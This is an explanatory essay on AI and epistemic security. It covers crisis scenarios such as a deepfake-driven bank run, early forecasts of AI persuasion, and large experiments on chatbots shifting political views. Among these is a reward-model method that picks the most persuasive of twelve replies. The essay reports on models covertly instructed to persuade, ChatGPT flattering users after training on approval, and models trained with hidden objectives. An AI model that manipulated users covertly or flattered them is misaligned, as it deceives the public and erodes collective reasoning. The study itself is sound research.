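# How advancing AI could change democratic discourse and public opinion over the long run

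## What epistemic security means and how AI bears on it

Epistemic security is a society's ability to protect the processes by which people produce reliable information, distribute it and use it in decisions. "Episteme" is Greek for knowledge, and in *Exploring epistemic security* (2022), the policy researcher Elizabeth Seger explained that epistemic security keeps knowledge safe in the way that financial security keeps money safe. This requires protecting the information ecosystem, meaning the people, media, platforms and machines through which a society produces, spreads and judges information. The ecosystem includes newspapers, scientific journals, family chat groups and, increasingly, AI systems that write, talk and search.

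AI makes it easier both to attack such an ecosystem and to defend it. People can use it to deceive the public, by writing thousands of posts or imitating a politician's voice, or to inform the public, by checking claims against their sources or answering voters' questions at any hour. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) pairs each class of danger with an opportunity. For example, AI could spread misinformation at scale, but it could also automate fact-checking. This pairing leaves open which side will grow faster and who will gain over time.

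### The technology and its two uses

Most of the systems at issue are language models, which developers train on large amounts of text so that they can write, translate, summarise and converse. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that works towards a goal over many steps with little human direction. It might search the web, write and publish a post, and adjust the next one based on the replies.

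After a model's initial training on text, developers shape its behavior through further training, called post-training. Companies use this stage to make their models more accurate or more careful about politics, but the same techniques can serve other ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts, notes that a model becomes more persuasive when developers train it on feedback about whether it convinced its users.

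Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers that determine its outputs. A company can close the account of a propagandist who uses its hosted chatbot, but it cannot stop the propagandist from running a downloaded copy on their own computer. A deepfake is realistic AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or imagery of a real person or event.

Offensive use here means using AI to deceive or covertly manipulate the public, or to flood it with so much content that it cannot judge well. Defensive use means using AI to verify, correct, detect, label or explain, so that people can judge better. The same model can be used for both, and some uses fit neither definition. For example, a party that openly runs a chatbot to argue for its candidate with true claims is persuading people without deceiving them. The line between manipulation and legitimate influence is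 hard to draw in practice, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how to draw it.

Researchers use the term "offence-defence balance" for how much a defender must spend to cancel the effect of an attacker's spending, and how that amount changes as both gain capability. Cybersecurity offers one reason to expect an uneven contest. Bengio and colleagues observe that defenders of critical systems hesitate to adopt AI tools that lack standard quality checks, while attackers face no such constraint. Public information has a similar asymmetry, since a newspaper that publishes a wrong AI-written fact-check damages its reputation, while a propagandist whose model invents a quotation loses very little.

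### From content to public opinion

Four steps lie between a piece of content and a change in public opinion.

1. Production: someone makes a message, a video or a chatbot that can hold a conversation.
2. Reach: people come across it and pay it some attention.
3. Change of belief: some of them shift their opinion. Experimenters usually measure this as a persuasive effect, the average difference in opinion, in percentage points, between people who saw the message or had the conversation and a control group who did not.
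4. Lasting effect: the shift survives long enough to matter, for instance until polling day.

An improvement in one step of persuasion may have little effect on the final result. Suppose a campaign spends $100 to win over one voter, $10 on making an advertisement and $90 on airtime. If AI cuts the production cost to $1, the total falls only to $91. These figures are invented, but Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it. They also give theoretical reasons to expect people's beliefs to change less outside the laboratory, where being wrong has consequences and people hear competing views.

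Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, followed a message through most of this chain. They randomly assigned 5,198 people to chat with a language model that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition, watch a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case, or, as a control, watch something unrelated. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points. On a broader index of attitudes, scored on a five-point scale, the chatbot moved people by 0.36 points and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, a little over half of each effect remained (0.21 and 0.20 points).

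The researchers then added the cost of reaching voters, and estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for the chatbot, against $100 for conventional campaigning. However, a campaign can buy more television time whenever it likes, but it cannot so easily get millions of voters to talk to its chatbot. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat of mass persuasion, and expected the risk to rise as use grows. They tested models from October 2024 and February 2025, which are old by the standards of late 2026.

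Reach is also the step that has changed most since then, because people now go to chatbots on their own. Bengio and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, up from 200 million a year earlier. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) gave a figure of 1.2 billion for all the company's products. An outside campaign still has to get voters into a conversation, but the company that runs the chatbot largely no longer has that problem.

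Defenders have to complete the same four steps. AI can draft a correction in seconds, but the correction does little good if it reaches different people from the rumour, or reaches the right people a day late. For this reason, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) proposes measuring epistemic security partly by "correction latency", the time a community takes to agree on whether something is authentic. This measure also takes into account how far verified rebuttals spread within the networks that saw the original. The paper also proposes measuring "verification load", the effort of checking, including the burden on honest people whose genuine material is doubted. Neither measure is yet a standard statistic, so it is hard to say whether a given society is becoming more or less secure.

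How long an effect must last depends on what the attacker wants. A shift in opinion that fades in five weeks is of little use to a party campaigning a year before an election, but a panic needs to last only minutes. In 2017, two men shouting on an underground platform at Oxford Circus in London set off a stampede among Christmas shoppers, and, as Seger recounts, false reports of gunfire on Twitter fed it. Nobody planned the stampede, but much of the research on epistemic security deals with crises like it, in which a belief can cause harm before anyone has had time to check it.

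### The workshops behind the 2020 report

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea of epistemic security its present form. The report came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a government research body. It defines an epistemically secure society as one that reliably averts threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. On this definition, a society can contain many false claims and still be secure, as long as its ways of assessing them keep working.

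CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* describes six invented crises that researchers worked through with a mixed group of professionals: a global health crisis, a character assassination, a state campaign of fake news, an economic collapse, xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the general population can no longer tell truth from fiction. For each crisis, the participants identified the groups involved and mapped how they affect one another. The map of the health crisis showed adversaries in red, those trying to contain the crisis in blue, the public and other affected groups in green, and places where an intervention might help in yellow.

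Several trends recurred across the maps. Modern technology lets hostile actors spread false information more widely and with less effort. Information is so abundant that attention has become scarce, which makes it harder to get an essential message to everyone who needs it and tempts publishers to trade accuracy for attention. Insular communities form quickly online and reject whatever challenges their views. Recommendation algorithms and text-generating systems make it harder for readers to judge how trustworthy a source is. Only the last of these trends concerns AI directly, and all of them were visible before ChatGPT was released.

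According to distillations/constellations' newsletter *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), the scenario work dates from 2018, before COVID-19, and included a pandemic with disputed origins and widespread disinformation. That scenario anticipated events fairly well, but the list was broad, so one match is little evidence of how likely the other scenarios are. The maps are more reliable for identifying a system's weaknesses than for predicting when it will fail.

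A society needs a certain level of epistemic security to prepare for and respond to the crises it faces. In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Seger (2023) argued that this level is rising. A country's epistemic security could therefore become inadequate even if its information ecosystem does not get worse.

### A bank run, step by step

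In September 2025 the British think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the method with 30 experts from industry, academia and government. Seger and five colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026). *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes the four scenarios. In one, deepfakes are used to blame a minority for a chemical attack by the far right. In another, the legal system breaks down because digital records are corrupted and evidence can't be verified. In a third, a foreign power exploits its control of digital infrastructure. The fourth, a run on Britain's banks, goes as follows.

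Hostile states spend a long time wearing down confidence in financial institutions through troll accounts, targeted falsehoods, and reporting that is exaggerated but has some basis. When small but real thefts from bank accounts come to light, people share them as proof of a cover-up. Official reassurance stops working, because people would expect it in a cover-up. Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, and deepfakes of trusted financial figures add to it. Customers rush to withdraw or transfer their money, and the banks' systems slow down and fail under the load. One bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, which the public takes as confirmation that the collapse is real. The BBC warns that false reports and deepfakes are circulating, but the warning is little help to customers who cannot open their accounts to check.

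In this scenario, AI supplies the fake experts and helps with scale, but the crisis also requires old computer systems, low trust in government (Seger cites a figure of 43% of Britons who consider it trustworthy) and a real theft. Her main precedent involves no deepfakes. In 2019, false rumours about Metro Bank spread on WhatsApp, helped by a real fall in its share price, and customers withdrew money even though the bank was solvent. For deepfakes, she cites a scam that used fabricated videos of trusted figures such as Martin Lewis, a British consumer champion, and cost one victim £76,000. Neither case shows a deepfake causing a crowd to act. Seger says such a crisis has not happened yet because the right combination of factors has not aligned, but that explanation would fit any plausible disaster that has not occurred.

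After a violent attack in Southport, in northern England, in July 2024, official information came late, and fabricated stories about the attacker's identity fuelled riots and violence against Muslims and migrants. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports a warning from CETaS, which has since studied the aftermath of real attacks, that people increasingly use AI tools to spread disinformation and incite violence after them. In Southport the delay mattered at least as much as the falsehoods, and a prompt, credible statement would have helped counter the rumours whatever tools people used to spread them.

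The experts found seven areas for action that recurred in all four scenarios:

- local and regional news
- media literacy
- provenance, meaning verifiable records of where a piece of media came from and how it was changed
- cybersecurity
- the management of risks from AI
- crisis protocols for online platforms
- the government's own emergency planning

### Three kinds of harm

Discussions of AI and public opinion often run together three harms that call for different remedies.

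Seger describes how mental shortcuts that usually serve people well can lead them to believe falsehoods. People tend to believe what many others seem to believe, so a swarm of automated accounts can make a fringe claim more convincing by making it look popular. People also trust familiar authorities, and a deepfake can show an authority saying something they never said.

People may instead stop believing anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this epistemic learned helplessness, a state in which people give up on finding the truth because telling it from falsehood has become too difficult. Seger gives the example of a text message warning of a high risk of a nuclear strike on the nearest major city. The recipient thinks it could well be fake and has no real way of knowing, which is dangerous even if no one has lied. Politicians can also exploit this distrust by dismissing genuine recordings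 as fabrications, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

The remaining harm is that a few actors may control what people learn. If citizens get their news and explanations from a handful of AI systems, whoever shapes those systems has great influence, even if each answer is only slightly biased. Summerfield and colleagues made this point when public chatbots had a combined audience that they put at over 100 million people a month. A bias that shifted the views of one user in a hundred would have affected a million people. With a billion users it would affect ten million, and no individual would have seen anything that looked like propaganda. Perry, in *New UK Prime Minister Should Elevate Defending Democracy Taskforce*, adds that citizens with AI agents may no longer need to enter shared online spaces. That would also leave fewer places where people could compare what their assistants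 had told them.

Control of this kind could be open, as when a company sets its model's policy on political questions, or hidden. Some researchers worry that an individual or small group could secretly influence a model's behaviour by tampering with it during development. Bengio and colleagues report that experimenters have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but that nobody has established whether such tampering is feasible in practice. Other researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it.

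Remedies for one harm can worsen another. Teaching people to spot fakes may make them less gullible but also more likely to dismiss a genuine video. A single trusted AI fact-checker could reduce both false belief and general distrust, but it would give its owner a great deal of power. Counting fakes is therefore a poor way to judge how a society is doing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends looking at the effect on coordination and response instead of treating the quantity of synthetic content as a sufficient measure of harm. By that test, one fake announcement during an evacuation might matter more than a large volume of AI-made trivia.

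### Who decides what is reliable

An obvious objection is that a state protecting "reliable information" has to decide which information is reliable, and governments have an interest in the answer. The measures that CSER offered as examples in 2020 included penalties for knowingly spreading false information, fines for organisations that skip minimum fact-checking, and certificates for "epistemically responsible" sources. A government could use any of these against a newspaper it disliked.

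*The Ethics of Cognitive Security* (Buzzell, 2023), a philosophy dissertation on how democracies defend themselves against information warfare, sets out the liberal case. Democracies do not know in advance which views are correct or which information will prove valuable, so they rely on free inquiry to find out. Some critics consider any domestic intervention of this kind illegitimate from the start. Buzzell was writing in October 2023, days after reports of an attack on a hospital in Gaza had spread worldwide within hours and set off protests and violence, and it was still unclear what had happened. An official body asked to rule on the story that first evening would have had to guess.

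Buzzell nevertheless rejects most of the charge that defence must be paternalist. He replies that a state can protect the health of the information environment without judging each item in it, much as environmental policy protects the conditions on which everyone depends. He prefers addressing root causes to filtering and removing content, even where addressing them requires deeper interference. The Global Forum for Media Development's *Epistemic security* similarly distinguishes information integrity, which concerns the quality of content, from epistemic security, which concerns the stability of the system that produces knowledge. *Verification, deliberation, accountability* likewise judges the health of a democracy by whether the three functions in the paper's title still work.

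In practice this means protecting procedures and sources. A digital signature on a video can show which camera recorded it and whether anyone has edited it since, while viewers still decide what the video proves. Support for local newspapers doesn't have to depend on what they print. Most of the seven areas that the Demos and CETaS experts identified concern procedures and sources, and they look easier to defend than the fines and certificates of 2020.

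The reply only partly answers the objection. Someone still has to decide which newsrooms receive money, whose signatures count and when a platform's crisis protocol takes effect. Procedural defences also take years to build, while a bank run is over in a day, so the pressure to rule on content will be strongest when the facts are least clear. Buzzell accepts that any account of a healthy information environment will be tentative and need continuous public discussion.

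AI companies face the same difficulty with less public oversight. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers must define truth before they can train a model to give true answers, and their definition then applies to every user at once. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that the legitimacy of such standards might depend on participatory processes rather than directives from developers, and proposes public logs of significant model updates and retracted falsehoods. These logs would let outsiders see when a company had changed its model's answer to a disputed question, but would not settle who is right.

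## The first forecasts of AI persuasion, 2020 and 2021

Two essays from before ChatGPT set out many of the arguments people still have about AI and persuasion. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued that tools for changing minds might well improve faster than people's defences against them. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes asked how such tools could matter much, given how rarely political messages change anyone's mind. Both essays are openly speculative. GPT-3, the best-known language model at the time, could write a convincing short news article but was erratic in conversation.

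### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

Kokotajlo described six kinds of tool:

- Analysers test many versions of a message and predict which will work on whom.
- Feeders are the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see.
- Chatbots talk to the target directly.
- Coaches advise a human persuader, using the target's past conversations.
- Drugs make people more suggestible.
- "Imperius curses", which take their name from a spell in *Harry Potter*, are inputs that make the target agree to whatever the attacker asks.

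He presumed the last kind would fail on humans but thought it might work on AI systems, because an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and try inputs on it until one succeeds. Analysers and feeders already existed in 2020. He considered selective reporting a much bigger problem than fake news.

He expected these tools to outpace defences for several reasons. People have traditionally protected themselves from propaganda by learning to recognise it, which worked partly because propagandists learned slowly, from noisy and delayed signs of success. A system in contact with a whole population can learn constantly, and might change its approach before its audience notices. Language models can also estimate a person's ideology from their writing, which makes opinion easy to measure and lets developers train a model to change it.

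Kokotajlo also saw plenty of room for persuasion to improve. He argued that some strategies work only on a particular kind of person and take more attempts to refine than any human persuader gets, but that a system with records of millions of similar conversations has enough. In his invented example, a chatbot flusters people with an argument about machine consciousness, then sympathises and changes the subject. A week later, half of them go along with an argument for machine rights that would otherwise have persuaded a tenth.

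Even small gains could matter because they compound. Kokotajlo called a 10% higher replication rate for an idea "a big deal". If each person who hears a message passes it on to 10% more people than before, the tenth round of sharing reaches about 2.6 times as many people.

He still expected a gradual and fairly modest decline, because defences would improve too, and did not think AI would drive the world insane. He worried that a society slightly worse at reasoning together would also be worse at noticing and solving its other problems, including dangerous AI. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools matter more than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

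The weakest part of this case is its account of the recent past. Kokotajlo felt that collective reasoning had deteriorated over the previous decade, despite search engines and Wikipedia, but he offered no measurements. Barnes had the impression that most people who had worried about such a decline had been wrong, and that social media probably did not increase polarisation.

### Barnes on the shortage of personal time

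Barnes started from evidence that mass persuasion mostly fails. Canvassing seemed to have very small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017. The propaganda effects that researchers had measured were typically a percentage point or two of vote share.

Her explanation was that most of the propaganda in those studies reached people for only minutes a week, while a friend or partner has years to influence them. Barnes thought friends and partners probably influence people's views far more, although good data are scarce. No campaign can supply every voter with a charismatic friend, but a company with a good enough model could. The AI would not have to be more persuasive per minute than a human, as long as people chose to spend many hours with it.

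She defined three systems and estimated how likely each was.

| System | What would count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | People talk to an AI for as long as they like, knowing that it may lie. Half of them then trust it above other sources for the next few days. | 15% |
| Companion bot | After some months, half of users have an emotional bond with an AI. It affects their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, and its controller chooses which opinions it conveys. | 30% |
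| Assistant bot | Half of users trust an AI above their friends on questions they cannot check, and let it filter their news. | 30% |

Barnes called these probabilities "very made-up". Each one requires two conditions to hold together, which helps explain why they look low for products that now sound familiar. The system had to be buildable with about $100 million of work on top of general progress in AI, and it had to be possible at least a year before AI capable of long-horizon strategic planning. Barnes thought that once such AI existed, the main danger would be AI systems that seek power, with persuasion as just one of their methods.

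She judged the threat from persuasion to be perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from standard alignment failure. She also suggested dividing the problem differently, with about a quarter of alignment-failure scenarios involving persuasion across a whole society.

### The price of training a persuader

Barnes used a short calculation to show that training data would not be an obstacle. A developer could pay people $20 an hour to chat with a model and then report their opinions. At that rate, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations, at about $3.33 each. The digital advertising industry spent roughly $400 billion in 2020, so this budget equals a little over two hours of its spending.

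The sum excludes the cost of computing and recruitment, and the responses it pays for are an imperfect measure of persuasion. People asked for their views right after a conversation may not answer sincerely, and their views may change within a month. Barnes recognised both problems and suggested follow-up surveys, which would raise the cost of each example.

Training a model to explain things honestly is harder than training it to persuade. A developer can find out whether a model persuaded someone by asking them, but needs an expert to check whether its explanation was correct. If the expert charges $100 an hour and takes ten minutes per answer, the same $100 million buys 6 million examples instead of 30 million. Barnes saw this gap as a special case of the alignment problem. Even a company with no interest in propaganda will tend to get a model that flatters customers' existing beliefs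 if it trains the model on their approval.

### Why strangers find it hard to manipulate people

Barnes doubted highly competent persuasion mainly on evolutionary grounds. Humans have always had an interest in manipulating one another and in avoiding manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy ways to manipulate them. She noted that MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control programme, had little success, and that faked photographs had long existed without causing much harm.

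The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier set out the argument more fully in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Communication lasts only if senders and receivers both benefit on average, because if listening mostly harmed receivers, they would evolve to stop. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to help them find something, since they have little reason to trust others. Humans rely on what others tell them for almost everything, and Mercier argues that they can do so because they check it, using what he calls "open vigilance".

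He therefore thinks our ancestors began suspicious and learned when to listen, and he rejects the idea of an arms race in which gullible humans slowly learned suspicion. If he is right, people faced with a flood of AI-made lies should stop listening before they start believing the lies. That would limit deception but add to the general distrust that makes genuine warnings useless.

Wiblin objected that evolution did not prepare people for professional marketing, just as it did not prepare them for snacks designed by food scientists. Mercier replied that people cope surprisingly well with both, and that even overweight people typically miss their calorie target by only about 10%. But people become overweight through small daily excesses, and a slight bias that someone meets every day could add up in the same way.

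The argument is strongest when the persuader is a stranger. In the abstract of *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), Mercier describes people as largely immune to mass persuasion, except by sources that have earned their trust or give good arguments. Barnes's assistant bot fits this exception because it earns trust by being right about things the user can check. Its owner could then use that trust to mislead the user about things that are harder to verify. Vigilance also does little against omission, since users can't evaluate a story that their assistant left out of the morning summary.

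A review of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* on the site Traditions of Conflict agrees that people are less gullible than commonly thought, but is not convinced that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. The evolutionary argument is about averages, so it can be true even if some people continue to be deceived.

### How an ideology could become permanent

Barnes was most worried about how persuasion would affect competition between ideologies. Religions and political movements tend to grow when they press their followers to recruit others and to raise their children as believers. Their growth is limited because some children drift away and because beliefs that conflict with reality are at some disadvantage. Persuasive AI could weaken both limits. People would then have reason to fear that a rival's AI might win over their children, and would restrict their families to tutors and news feeds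 from their own side. In the extreme, society would split into isolated groups that cannot cooperate, or an authoritarian state would keep its citizens' belief indefinitely. In either case, society would find it hard to correct its mistakes.

There is some evidence that parents have a motive. By Barnes's figures, about 25% of people in Britain and 40% in the United States in 2016 would have been unhappy if their child married a supporter of the opposing party. It is unclear whether AI could satisfy that wish, since children also meet teachers, friends and employers whom their parents did not choose.

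In a comment on Barnes's essay, Kokotajlo proposed a more mundane route that doesn't require charming chatbots. If AI let one censor do the work of a hundred and made propaganda twice as effective, an ideology whose supporters had these tools could spread and become entrenched. This route needs fewer assumptions because governments already pay for censorship and propaganda. Barnes cites estimates that Chinese party workers wrote about 500 million social media posts, or 0.5% of the total.

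Using AI to defend against misinformation could also entrench beliefs. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, Western technology companies attach automatic corrections to doubtful posts and tune the corrections to change readers' minds. The companies rely on experts and authorities to decide which beliefs to promote, and end up with something very close to a persuasion system. Even a sincere effort to make AI truthful could make today's mistakes harder to correct.

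She also thought there was probably a "point of no return". If people adopt truthful assistants and filters before strong persuasion arrives, the filters can protect them. If persuasion comes first, whoever controls it can co-opt any later attempt to certify which systems are truthful. So she urged AI companies to work on truthfulness early, before anyone had much to gain by corrupting it.

### When more resources favour the defender

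Kokotajlo's forecast depends on what happens when attackers and defenders both grow stronger. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had studied this problem for invasions and cyberattacks in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). They use a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. They increase A and D in a fixed ratio and see which side benefits.

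Take a program with N undiscovered flaws. Attacker and defender search independently, each unit of effort finds one flaw, and the attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it. The expected number of usable flaws is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The formula multiplies the number of flaws the attacker finds by the share the defender misses. With ten flaws and two units of effort each, the attacker expects 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 usable flaws. If both sides double their effort to four units, the attacker expects 2.4. At eight units each, the number falls back to 1.6, and at ten it is zero. When the two sides are equal, doubling their effort therefore favours the defender once each already finds more than a third of the flaws.

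Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and list four conditions that together produce it:

- At low investment, the attacker can find gaps that the defender has left.
- At high investment, the defender can cover every point of attack.
- A fully covered point is safe.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

Missile defence probably breaks the second condition, because a ship can fire only a limited number of interceptors. If each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting its missile, doubling both sides' missiles doubles the number that get through.

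They left even phishing to future work and did not analyse persuasion, but the same conditions apply to it. A fact-checker who answers rumours one at a time is in the same position as the ship. Suppose a check stops a rumour 80% of the time. Then 100 rumours and 100 checks leave 20 rumours circulating, while 200 of each leave 40. People can always invent more falsehoods, so the fact-checker never covers them all. But the damage may grow more slowly than the number of surviving rumours, because they compete for the same limited attention.

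A tool that checked everything its user read would protect that user even against rumours nobody had yet invented. Because the number of readers is finite, unlike the number of possible rumours, defenders could in principle give such a tool to most of the population. Doubling both sides' resources is therefore more likely to favour the defender when the defence protects people or channels than when it responds to individual claims.

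The harder condition to meet is that defending a point must make it safe. A correction may not change someone's mind as reliably as a patch closes a software flaw. Mercier remarks that people who refuse vaccines or believe in conspiracy theories have all heard the accurate version somewhere, so defenders could reach everyone and still fail to persuade some of them. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the defender gains when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. If propagandists and fact-checkers use similar models, fact-checkers may be able to generate the likely arguments in advance and prepare answers.

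### Whether truth wins when every side has strong tools

A more hopeful argument is that persuasion tools might cancel each other out and leave the truth with an advantage. If both sides of a debate have software that finds the best case for their view, the side with better evidence can make the stronger case. Kokotajlo thought this possible but unlikely, because two decades of widespread internet use had not had that effect.

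One reader of Kokotajlo's essay disagreed, suggesting that a few powerful groups tend to dominate a new medium at first and that debate becomes more truthful as others join in. Kokotajlo replied that science, business and sports betting do seem to move towards the truth, while religion and politics do not. Feedback is a plausible reason for the difference, since a gambler who believes something false soon loses money, while a voter who is wrong about immigration is hardly affected personally by the error.

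Mercier's evidence supports the hopeful view within limits. When experimenters give people a logic puzzle with a tempting wrong answer and then show them a good argument for the right one, most change their minds quite easily. But anyone can demonstrate the answer to such a puzzle in a minute, and few political disputes have answers like that. Propagandists can also work entirely with true statements by choosing which ones to repeat.

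Equal tools do not guarantee equal reach either. Suppose a true message persuades three in every hundred people who hear it and a false one persuades two. If the false message reaches twice as many people, it persuades four people for every three persuaded by the true one. The truth can prevail only if people hear both sides, and people in the isolated groups that Barnes described would not.

### What has come true since

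Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, published in August 2021, turned his argument into a year-by-year story. By 2024, political campaigns would be training models on polls that showed which content shifted opinion. By 2026, AI assistants would have arrived, and the internet would have split into territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda: one for the Western left, one for the Western right, one for the Chinese Communist Party and one for Putin.

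His forecasts about the technology held up well. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 19 of his 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 as totally correct. In Clara Collier's interview with him, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he said he had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and put the real number in the billions. Assistants also arrived on schedule. Barnes's premise that people would willingly spend time with AI has therefore come true, and many now ask it about politics. The number of users does not show whether half of them trust it more than their friends, which was her test.

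Barnes was also right about training on approval. Kokotajlo and Collier discussed ChatGPT's tendency to flatter users, and Kokotajlo said someone at OpenAI had told him that the product teams were in effect training the model to keep users and sell subscriptions. His account is second-hand, but it matches the incentive Barnes described.

The propaganda forecast was much less accurate. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed" on it. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on the later forecast *AI 2027*, also counts it among the failures. The internet did not divide into four territories. Some users left X for Bluesky, but plenty of people on the left stayed.

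Kokotajlo was unsure why. Governments and parties may have adopted the tools more slowly than he feared, or technology companies, which in 2021 seemed increasingly willing to steer debate through moderation, may have become less willing. He also saw a technical obstacle, because a company that wanted to shift its users' politics would need to measure its success and use the results in training. Barnes's calculation covers paid volunteers in short conversations, and tracking ordinary users' opinions over months is much harder.

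He was very uncertain about his verdict because the people who run covert accounts do not publish their results. A failed forecast of visible propaganda is only weak evidence about covert propaganda. He thought the effect of covert propaganda might be negligible or as large as he had predicted.

Defences against AI persuasion have arrived more slowly than AI assistants. Barnes had most hope for tools that identify manipulative systems or filter what people read, and doubted that teaching people to resist would scale. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes something close to her filter, a separate model that monitors a user's conversation with an AI, and notes that few countermeasures have been proposed. The evidence on teaching is better than she expected. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that about 15 minutes of training made people harder for an AI to persuade. Warnings take even less time.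 *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a few sentences explaining that language models can have motives beyond accuracy. One version also told participants which side the AI had been instructed to argue, which a covert propagandist would not disclose.

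## Experiments on how far chatbots shift political views

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what was then the largest set of experiments on how conversations with AI change political opinions. The experiments used something close to Barnes's scheme for training a persuader.

Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers recruited adults in Britain through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The preprint reports 76,977 participants. The published version reports 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once.

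### Nineteen models and 707 issues

Each person first read a political statement, for instance that Britain should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They rated from 0 to 100 whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. They then exchanged messages with one of 19 language models and answered the same questions again. The model had written instructions (the prompt) to argue for the policy without disclosing that it was trying to persuade. People in the control group chatted about non-political topics such as dogs or working from home. The 707 statements used were balanced between left and right.

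Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but political conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. They moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points relative to the control group.

Talking with a chatbot changed people's views more than reading an argument it had written. A 200-word argument by GPT-4o shifted readers' views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o shifted views by 2.9 points more than that. For GPT-4.5, the written argument shifted views by 6.9 points and conversation by 3.6 points more. When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

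The team also checked the accuracy of the models' messages. GPT-4o picked out every checkable claim, 466,769 in all, and a version with web search rated the accuracy of each. Using one AI model to check others is a weakness, so two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 of the messages. Their average ratings correlated with the AI ratings at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, where 1 is a perfect correlation. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check is less informative about the ratings of other models' messages.

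### Size, training and personal data

Larger models were more persuasive. The researchers measured size by compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's first training, and found a gain of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase:

gain in points ≈ 1.59 × log₁₀(new compute / old compute)

The best models of early 2025 shifted people's views by about 10.6 points. By this formula, a model with ten times their compute would shift views by 1.6 points more, and one with a hundred times their compute by 3.2 points more.

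Post-training mattered more than model size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, which was the same size. A developer would need roughly 160 times the compute to get the same gain from size alone. The researchers found no reliable benefit from size among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed between the two versions, so outsiders can't tell whether the increase was intentional.

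Personal data made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive, although Kokotajlo had expected AI to discover strategies that work only on a particular kind of person. The researchers used what they knew about each participant in three ways. They put the person's initial rating and written reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included this information, and used the information to select replies. The second and third methods also used nine further facts, such as age, ideology and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added as much as one point. This suggests that people respond to the same arguments in much the same way. The result is weaker evidence about an assistant that has talked to its user for years, because the models in the experiment had only a short profile of each participant.

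### Choosing the best of twelve replies

The most successful training method left the persuading model unchanged and added a second model to choose among its replies. It worked as follows.

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, for which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved.
2. They cut each conversation into partial versions: the first turn, the first two turns, and so on.
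3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how far the person's opinion would move by the end. Engineers call such a predictor a reward model.
4. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies to every message from the participant.
5. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This selection added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open-weight models achieved without it. The smallest model tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no reliable difference.

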